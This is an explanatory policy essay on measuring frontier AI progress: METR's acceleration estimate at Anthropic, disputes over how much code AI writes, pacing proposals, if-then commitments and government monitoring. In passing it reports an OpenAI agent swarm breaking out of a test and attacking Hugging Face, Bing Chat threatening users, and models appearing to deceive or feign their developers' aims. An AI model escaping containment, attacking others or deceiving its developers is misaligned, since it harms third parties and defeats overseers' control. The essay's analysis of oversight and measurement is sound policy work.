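# Making AI policy specific: the case for public measurement of frontier AI progress

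## What is being measured, and why outsiders cannot see it

Measuring frontier AI progress means putting figures on what the most capable general-purpose AI models can do, how fast they are improving, and how much of the work of building them is now done by AI systems. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train these models; they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of what governments and the public know about the models comes from these companies. That became a political problem in 2026 because the companies' own staff and executives began to warn that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and almost nobody outside could tell whether they were right.

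### From training run to release

A model begins as a very large collection of random numbers inside a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. In pretraining, the developer runs the program over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. This takes a lot of compute, or processing power, and produces a system that can continue text well but is poor at following instructions. To make the system useful to people, the developer then trains it on examples of good answers and has it repeatedly attempt tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, reinforcing whatever led to success.

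Developers test a model while they are still developing it. Staff score it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and look for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. Employees also start using the model in their own work, often well before anyone else can. If the developer then releases the model, it usually also publishes a system card, which describes the tests and their results.

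Internal use matters more here than it would at a car maker, because the employees are working on the next model. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides that work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). The use of AI systems to take over parts of either is called AI research automation. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable, but that it might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

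### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A figure about AI progress may describe what models can do, how fast that changes, how much of the development work AI does, or how well anyone supervises that work. People regularly quote a figure for one of these as if it measured another.

A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, keeps the best-known series, which uses a 50% success rate. According to Anthropic's summary, its model Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of twelve hours. Measuring the rate of change requires results from a series of dated models, on a scale where the steps are comparable. On the time-horizon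 scale, Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven.

The amount of work AI does is an even less direct measure of the rate of progress. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This does not mean that Anthropic's models were improving eight times as fast. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Speeding up one step of a process also often just moves the bottleneck, which at Anthropic moved to human code review. If a company's experiments are waiting for chips, writing code faster may do little to improve its models.

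The same caution applies to a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model, in which Claude must make a small training program run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In a footnote, Anthropic warns against reading this striking capability result as a speedup of real training.

Supervision has the fewest figures. When AI agents write code and run experiments, a person or another system has to check their work. The oversight gap is the difference between the checking that work needs and the checking it gets. One piece of evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports that an automated Claude reviewer, run over past changes to the company's code, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is useful, but it covers only bugs that had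 already caused visible problems, and it relies on one Claude model to check code increasingly written by another.

### What stays inside the companies

Public benchmarks provide a good deal of information about the capability of released models, but they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic acknowledges that this requires direct evidence from within AI companies.

Outsiders have difficulty seeing progress partly because the best models are not public. Anthropic's chart of code output marks Mythos Preview twice, once when employees got it and again at release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on three recent models that Anthropic had not released, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,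 their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. Anyone scoring Anthropic's public models in early November was therefore missing a model that had finished training more than three months before, as well as two later ones.

Only one direct comparison is available between estimates with and without unreleased models. The system card of Haiku 5.5, a released model, put the recent rate of Anthropic's progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate, while METR estimated 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to new models that Anthropic had not yet launched. Both estimates use Anthropic's version of a capabilities index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are statistically hard to tell apart.

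The unreleased models may matter more for the shape of the curve than for the number. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. "Rule out" is strong for three extra data points. Still, a single jump and a lasting acceleration lead to very different forecasts for the following year, and only people with access to the internal scores could begin to choose between them. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other non-public data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

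Like secrecy, caution about release widens the gap and leaves the public evidence further behind. Testing takes time, and governments can add to the delay. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials examined what it could do.

Even if every model were public, the records behind them would still be private. According to Infobae, METR needed data on training and compute, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Compute records matter because a model's sharp improvement may come from better methods or just from a bigger training run, and the two have different implications for future progress. METR could say with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but outsiders have to guess the size of a training run from what they know of a company's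 total chip supply. Only the employer knows who worked on what and how much of the work an AI system did.

Employees could in principle fill some of the gaps, but many have signed agreements that forbid it. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter saying that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies, The Hill reported. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens within the frontier companies, so observers and policymakers find it difficult to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating.

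### The demand for figures, 2021 to 2026

The idea that someone other than the developers should track AI progress predates the alarm about it. In 2021, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of its June essay, and Jess Whittlestone proposed that governments monitor AI development themselves. After public calls in 2023 for a moratorium on frontier development, *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that these calls were not tied to any test of what models could do. The paper examined how developers might agree to pause if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. In that scheme, one model's test results trigger a pause, regardless of how fast the field is advancing.

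In 2026, the speed of frontier development became the central issue. By June, METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information on how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). That same month, Anthropic wrote in an essay that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that it expected to do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require verifying that rivals in several countries had actually slowed down. The essay acknowledges that this is hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many other uses, and a company that continues in secret may take the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic's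 companion framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for more ordinary measures: published summaries of test results, regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability advances. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories are asking for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a count that found signatures from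 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are approximate because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, US congressman Gottheimer (2026) used it to argue for mandatory rules.

The letter mentions existing work to monitor the release of frontier models but does not say what to measure next. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, a signatory whom thezvi quotes, was more specific. He wanted to begin with domestic transparency about frontier training, internal deployment, the pace of progress, and risks and safeguards, which are roughly the things outsiders cannot see. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter too soft. He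 doubted that security measures and oversight would hold once AI systems were improving themselves in earnest. If he is right, good results on measures of supervision would be falsely reassuring, and the thing to measure is how close AI systems are to that point.

According to the letter, competitive pressure kept companies from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a similar view across the industry, that a slowdown might soon be necessary but no company could risk going first.

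On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter and called for pacing to begin. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do with greater abilities. He thought the calls of 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, but that models had since become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how alignment succeeds and fails.

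Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process. The plan does not list measuring the rate of progress as one of their tasks, although a limit on that rate cannot work unless somebody measures it.

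The replies showed that people understood the proposal differently. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, every public benchmark would show a slowdown while their internal models kept improving. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, whether or not they are released. To check for pacing in that sense, evaluators would have to test models while they were still internal.

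Others rejected pacing outright, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the *Global Times* described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of its governance. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, collects these reactions along with more suspicious ones, including the theory that the essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation. That theory is hard to test from outside. A company about to sell shares gains from looking both fast and careful, which is a reason to want figures that somebody else has checked.

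Some disclosures followed. In September, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude leads. Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. McCandlish said METR's work had begun well before the pacing commitment and was separate from it. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks".

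## Why vague claims make poor policy

The claim that AI is advancing too fast was behind most of what happened in 2026. People with incompatible plans could agree with it because it didn't commit them to anything. Elon Musk, for example, endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing while doubting that research would slow down.

### From a claim to a rule

A rule requires someone to act under a stated condition, so somebody has to be able to check whether the condition holds. Nobody can check whether AI is advancing "too fast" unless the claim is made more specific. It names no quantity, so it is unclear whether to examine test scores, research output or the amount of code that AI writes. It also gives no baseline against which to judge the speed. Claims without a date are hard to check too, because someone who expects disaster "soon" can go on expecting it for decades without being wrong.

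When a duty is vague, the company that would have to carry it out decides by default whether it applies, because the company holds the records. A company with a model ready to sell would probably rarely decide that the duty applies.

Vague claims also make disagreements harder to resolve. Suppose one person says that AI is speeding up, meaning that test scores are rising faster than in 2024, and another denies it, meaning that the economy looks much the same. Both can be right. More evidence won't settle their disagreement, because each accepts only evidence about the quantity they have in mind.

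Anyone who wants a rule should first state the concern as a claim that could turn out to be false. A vague warning may still be true, and it can be useful in getting people to look. The law also uses vague standards such as "reasonable care", but courts have had a very long run of cases to work out what that phrase means, and there are almost none on frontier AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, suggest that courts could start by comparing a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

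A policy can set a rule without defining the condition that triggers it. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) proposed a treaty that depends on how close AI comes to escaping human control, and left the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries to decide how close is too close. A commenter objected that this left the institutes to work out the crucial details of the supposed solution. Delegating a technical question to technical experts is reasonable, but until they answer it, the signatories would not know when the treaty's terms apply.

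### If-then commitments

One remedy is to write the condition and the response together, in advance. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes commitments that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea the year before. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

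Karnofsky's worked example concerns a model that could advise an amateur on building a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur is probably college-educated, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. The commitment takes effect when a model reaches a "tripwire" capability, which here means that its advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. Even in this careful example, he leaves open how much damage would count as catastrophic.

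Evaluations are tests that show how near a model is to the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give amateurs the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group who had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment. Testers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of a future AI in a chat window to find out where amateurs need help. Most often they just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these questions is easier than the real task, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model could help an amateur make the weapon. A commitment therefore needs a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present.

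The "then" half of an if-then commitment must be specific too. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person seeking dangerous advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A team of testers tries to break the release safeguards and approves them only if it fails. The commitment must also specify which safeguards each capability requires. In 2024, Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capabilities and safeguards but left the company to match them case by case.

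The last issue is enforcement. Karnofsky thinks companies will not keep voluntary promises for long when large commercial opportunities tempt them to break them, and he expects the scheme to need outside auditors and eventually regulation. In the meantime, he allows for an escape clause that lets a company drop its commitment if a rival without one is close to building more capable models. That clause is also a trigger, so "close to" and "more capable" need defining as much as the tripwire does.

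If-then commitments are attractive because people can accept them without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year expects the safeguards to start then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than some tests. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people writing such commitments in 2020 would have promised to halt development once AI appeared to deceive or pretended to share its developers' aims, and that models have since done these things or come close. Nobody actually made that promise, and it is easy to choose the conditions in hindsight. Still, the example shows how readily people get used to something they might once have called a reason to stop, which is the best argument for writing the condition down early.

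Karnofsky's commitments can't be applied directly to the pace of progress, because they concern what one model can do, while "too fast" describes a series of models. He also says they suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harms that accumulate through many small events. A commitment about pace could keep the same structure, but it would have to specify a rate of progress instead of a capability.

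### Does AI write 90% of the code?

In March 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The forecast had a number and a deadline, but people still could not agree on whether it had come true, because Amodei had not said whose code he meant or how to count it.

One reading of the forecast is that it covers all code everywhere. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, about the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, meaning the software that a company runs. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the gap between code generated and code used is real. In an online forum thread titled *Dario Amodei*, two readers disagreed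 about how to measure code, not about any fact. One judged the forecast false "in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is not a relevant metric. The other replied that lines were a natural way to measure an amount of code and probably what Amodei had meant.

Amodei understood his forecast to be about Anthropic and some of its customers. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's head, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

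Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* first defined which code to count. It included code of a kind that human employees write or might have written, probably measured by what they commit to the company's shared repositories. It excluded code that models produce during their own training, and probably one-off scripts. On that definition, it estimated Claude's share at around 50% and judged the forecast wrong. The share was probably closer to 90% if one counted everything that was at all useful, including scripts that somebody ran once and threw away. Although outsiders cannot repeat the estimate, because it relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, they know what it measures.

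Redwood Research also expected the forecast to come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it, or between December 2025 and June 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its method undercounts Claude's share, because the system that attributes lines to Claude has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically. Excluding that generated code would raise Claude's share, perhaps past 90%, so the forecast is hard to score even with official figures.

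Other published figures use still other definitions. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure with a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar, and notes that the two cover different work.

| Share | Whose code, and when | What counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | Anthropic, October 2025 | Merged lines written by AI | Redwood Research |
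| Over 80% | Anthropic, May 2026 | Lines merged into production and traceable to Claude | Anthropic |
| 90% or more | Anthropic, leadership's estimate | The same plus scripts and experimental code | Anthropic |
| 75% | Google, April 2026 | New code that AI generates and engineers approve | EconoTimes |
| 42% | Sonar's respondents, 2025 | Code that AI "generated or significantly assisted", by their own estimate | EconoTimes |

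Headlines rarely include these definitions. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* separates the two Anthropic figures in its text, but its title gives only the larger one and doesn't mention that it includes scripts and experiments.

The unit of measurement matters as much as the boundary. Suppose that in one day Claude makes one 900-line change to a company's code and people make nine 10-line changes. Claude has written 91% of the lines and made 10% of the changes, and the company could put either figure in a press release.

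Some code also does not last. HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*, a Japanese news summary of a Google research paper, describes a measure called code survival, the share of AI-written lines that are still in place and unmodified after 14 days. In a blind comparison involving 29,000 of Google's developers, a model trained on the company's internal data improved survival by 16.8% over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The improvement alone does not show the survival rate, which can change AI's share of the code that remains. If AI writes 75 of every 100 new lines, and a third of its lines are gone two weeks later while all the human-written lines remain, AI's share of the remaining lines is 67%.

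### Why a high share need not mean a large gain

Even if everyone agreed that AI writes 90% of the code, that figure would not establish how much more productive engineers had become. Writing only a tenth of the code might suggest a tenfold gain, but Redwood Research guessed that the gain was less than twofold. AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value, which greatly increases AI's share of the code but only slightly increases useful output. Staff may also use AI more than is efficient in order to learn how. One reader of the post would have expected at least a fourfold gain, arguing that if the figure covers only merged code, and engineers answer for what they merge, a gain below twofold implies that quality has fallen a long way.

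Part of the disagreement disappears when we account for the work engineers do besides coding. If an engineer spends half the week on code and AI takes over nine-tenths of that, with no time needed for checking, the old week's work takes 55% of a week, a 1.8-fold gain. A fourfold gain would require AI to help with the engineer's other work too, or that work to take up much less of the week to begin with.

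Kwa (2026), writing as a METR researcher but giving his own opinion, with which some colleagues disagree, works from a more informative figure than the share: Anthropic's report that code output per person had risen eightfold. He uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function. Research output Y depends on the amount of code C and the amount of everything else N, such as planning experiments and reading results:

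Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

β is the fraction of working time spent on code before AI. If code output grows M-fold and nothing else changes, research output grows by a factor of M^β. If M is 8 and β is one half, that factor is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes a particular degree to which extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa tries a wide range of other values, and the result stays within about 3% of 2.8. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will have moved their time away from coding. Their output could then have grown eightfold only if AI sped up coding enormously, which would have freed a lot of time for the other work. These two effects nearly cancel when output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight. The estimate is much more sensitive to β. Kwa sets β at 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked found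 reasonable, but says he is very unsure of the true value. The same formula gives 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%.

The quality of the code matters too. In an earlier METR trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long, the middle of that range, the eightfold rise is really 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping most with the least important code, which reduces the gain for researchers to about twofold. People may also write things they do not need because it has become easy and fun. Weighing all this, he estimates a gain of about 2.5 times, or more if AI also helps with work other than coding.

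Research needs chips as well as people, so a 2.8-fold gain for researchers speeds up progress on Anthropic's models by less than that. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute. By that formula, research as a whole speeds up about 1.8 times if compute stays the same. The eightfold rise in code therefore corresponds to less than a doubling of research speed. This calculation doesn't use the share of code that AI wrote, and Claude could write 90% of a company's code without the company producing any more of it.

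Google has since moved away from citing the share of code AI writes. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that by October 2026 Pichai, Google's chief executive, was calling the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports the figures he cited instead. In the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its latest AI model, engineers submitted 30% more code changes, and rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change that caused trouble, fell by a third. These figures are closer to what people want to know because they combine output with a sign of quality, but they also need a definition. If the number of rollbacks fell by a third, the rate per change fell by almost half; if Pichai meant the rate, the number fell by only about 13%.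 Mint points out that the figures cannot show how much of the improvement is due to AI or whether it will last. Faults that take longer than a month to surface would also not appear in them yet.

### Rewriting "AI is advancing too fast"

The forecast about code had a quantity and a date but no settled unit, and nothing followed from its being true or false. A claim that can support a rule needs more. One version of the general worry would be:

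*Between January and June 2027, the best model at a given developer, released or not, gained points on a named capabilities index at more than twice that developer's average yearly rate for 2024 and 2025. If so, the developer opens its training and testing records to outside evaluators within 30 days, and starts no larger training run until they have reported or 90 days have passed.*

The quantity is the score of the company's best model, "released or not", so a company can't appear slow by withholding its models. The unit is index points per year, the baseline is the company's own record, and the threshold is a doubling. The consequence has a deadline and an end. The numbers are only examples, and no evidence requires a doubling rather than a 50% rise. The threshold is the right place to define "too fast", because that depends on how much risk people will accept.

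Stating the claim precisely reveals a problem with measurement uncertainty that the slogan hid. METR estimated the recent speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A comparable measurement would leave it unclear whether this developer had crossed the threshold of two. The rule therefore has to specify whether only the central estimate or the whole interval must exceed two. The first choice will sometimes delay a company unnecessarily, and the second will miss some real accelerations.

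The opponents from the previous section could now disagree about a specific proposal. Jensen Huang might accept the measurement but reject the consequence. Nate Soares might answer that opening the records after progress has doubled in speed is too late. Someone whose main fear is unsupervised AI would want to measure something else, such as the share of AI-written changes that no person has read.

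### Objections to demanding precision

People who oppose regulation can block it by repeatedly demanding more precise numbers. The dispute over evidence-based AI policy is largely about this danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. In an article that year, which Casper and colleagues quote, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Such policy is costly if the risk turns out not to be real, and supporters of this view want to know how much danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine.

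Casper and colleagues reply that industries have used this argument before. Tobacco and fossil fuel interests called for more research for decades while the harm continued. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also see the evidence on AI as lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so harms that show up only in society at large get less attention. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

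The paper recommends regulation that would help governments gather evidence. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. A lack of evidence can justify delaying substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. The paper lists fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, documenting compute use and protecting whistleblowers. Its response to the objection that these measures are a burden is that the largest developers had already promised the most demanding of them.

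The two camps' policy proposals are closer than their slogans suggest, though they still disagree about who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete. By 2025 the advocates of evidence-based policy were asking for testing before release, more disclosure by large developers and legal protection for outside researchers. Their 2024 article had called for a blueprint that matches policy responses to conditions in society, which Transformer found strikingly similar to if-then commitments. Casper and colleagues criticized the article's milestones as "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when they had been met. Proposals from either camp can be too vague.

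A reporting duty, like a label, can be exact without any proof of harm. A government can require every frontier developer to state each quarter what share of its merged lines of code its AI wrote, using a common definition, without first showing that the share is dangerous. Only a rule that restricts development, as a ban does, has to wait until a threshold is reached. Some of the critics' worry still applies, because a company that doesn't want to reach a threshold can delay reporting the figure. A rule can address this by starting the review when the figure is late.

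A second objection is that precise rules come too early and lock in the wrong quantity. For example, Google publicised the share of its code written by AI for about two years, as it rose from 25% to 75%, and then its chief executive dismissed the measure. A 2024 law requiring a review once AI wrote half of a company's code would now apply permanently to Google and Anthropic, whatever their models could do. Karnofsky expects similar problems in his own subject, writing that many of today's tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after a year or two. Targets also invite gaming, which is a problem for rule design.

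Mistakes are easier to find in a precise claim than in a vague one. Because people had defined the share of code written by AI in several ways, they could see that the results differed and work out why the figure was a poor measure of productivity. They could not have learned as much from the claim that "AI is transforming how we write software". But this advantage depends on someone being able to replace a measure once it fails. Legislatures can't do that in an afternoon, as companies can, which is a reason to put the duty to measure in the statute and the choice of measure somewhere easier to amend.

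In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (2024), Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute points out that AI developers are still discovering what their own systems can do. In most industries, by contrast, the regulator's problem is that companies know more than it does. Howell draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished quantifiable risk from unquantifiable uncertainty. She argues that European and American rules require tangible, countable things such as registered officers and audited plans, but leave the behaviour of the systems as uncertain as before.

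This objection is strong against any rule that requires a company to forecast harm, but weaker against a rule about what has already happened. Records exist of how many lines of code Claude wrote last month and how fast scores rose last year, even if nobody has yet counted them properly. Insiders' ignorance is a reason to count. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Companies may also prefer not to find out. Casper and colleagues cite common legal advice against putting dangers in writing, where an opposing lawyer could find them, and argue that firms will keep following it until the law requires the documents.

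No test removes the uncertainty about what a model might do under new conditions. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, which is why his commitments have a buffer. Howell would rely on people experienced in judging under uncertainty. Crossing a threshold can require a company to show such people its records while there is still time to act on what they find, and need not automatically stop the training run.

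## Choosing what to measure, and for whom

A figure on AI progress is only worth collecting if somebody can use it, and users' needs differ. A regulator can work with a confidential report full of technical detail, while a voter needs one public number that is hard to misread. The early proposals for measuring AI were written mainly for government, which also has the most power to obtain figures.

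### The 2021 proposal

US lawmakers introduced seven AI bills in June 2020. *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (Stanford HAI, 2020) describes a workshop where researchers asked whether policymakers had accurate data about AI, or any agreed measures of its benefits and risks. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build the capacity to gather this information themselves.

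Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which is repeating measurements to track changes. Their main example was facial recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others. The next year the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Both were occasional audits, but companies update their products all the time, so a system that passes a test in March could fail it in June. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test continuously.

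They also wanted governments to monitor research by tracking which fields attract the most papers, how fast benchmark scores rise, and how much computing power, data and money go into notable results. Where no good measure existed, governments could create one. Amazon ran a yearly competition for robots that pick items from shelves, but ended it after 2017, apparently because the company was disappointed with the progress. Private owners can end their measures whenever they want, which is a good reason for a government to keep its own.

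The government would set the questions and keep the core datasets and tools, while universities and companies did some of the work under contract. This would also train officials who could advise other departments. Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government might set up a measurement body with no connection to policymakers. They therefore recommended starting with small pilots, each answering a question policymakers already had.

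The information would improve several kinds of decision. Regulators could check that a product still met a legal limit after an update, and officials could agree on common methods for assessing a system's impact. Public rankings, like energy labels on appliances, would help buyers choose and give companies a reason to compete on fairness or safety. Research funders could look for fields where scores were rising despite few researchers, or where many papers had produced little improvement. Governments could compare their country's AI research with other countries' and get early warning of new risks. A surge of work on AI for cyberattacks, for example, might lead a government to spend more on defence.

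*Measuring AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied a prototype of this kind of monitoring to three research areas, including speaker recognition and image synthesis.

In a footnote to their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments should not seek more access to corporate information than a standard customer could expect. This limit mattered less then, because products and papers revealed a good deal. In 2026, companies used their best models internally for months before release, so a government with only a customer's access would have been monitoring old models.

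### Inflation, injuries and training runs

Governments already monitor many things they don't control. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) compares monitoring AI to tracking inflation, for which statisticians combine thousands of prices into one estimate, and to the COVID-19 dashboards that guided health policy. It also cites workplace injuries, which employers in many countries report to the authorities, and data breaches, which companies in the EU must report within 72 hours.

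Workplace injury statistics are probably a closer comparison than inflation, though inflation is more appealing. Statisticians can read prices in a shop, but a frontier developer's records are private. Similarly, employers know about injuries at work and may have reasons not to disclose them. Countries supplement employers' reports with surveys of households and employers, and a survey of AI researchers could supplement developers' reports in the same way. The Institute warns that firms may under-report incidents for fear of penalties, and that changes in reporting standards make it harder to compare years.

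Governments can obtain information that other monitors cannot. Research groups such as Epoch AI estimate the size of training runs largely from what developers publish, so they miss unreleased models. In 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, citing competition and safety. A government could require standard reports, receive trade secrets in confidence, and ask cloud providers how much compute their customers use. The Institute suggested that Britain start with a national record of AI failures, regular figures on compute, and a request that developers give notice of large training runs.

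Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* set out in June 2023 how such notice might work. Three leading developers had just promised the British government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that access alone would give officials enough foresight, because it would come after training, and officials can't tell how much compute went into a model by trying it out.

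Under their voluntary pilot, a developer planning an unusually large or general model would send the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report". It would cover the compute (including the amount and the type and location of the chips) and test results, including those for dangerous abilities such as designing weapons. Ideally, officials would receive a version at least a month before training began and another at least a month before release. A policy manager and two technical experts would analyse the reports and advise standards bodies, regulators and national security officials. Whittlestone was now asking for reports on models that did not yet exist, less than two years after asking for information that any customer could see.

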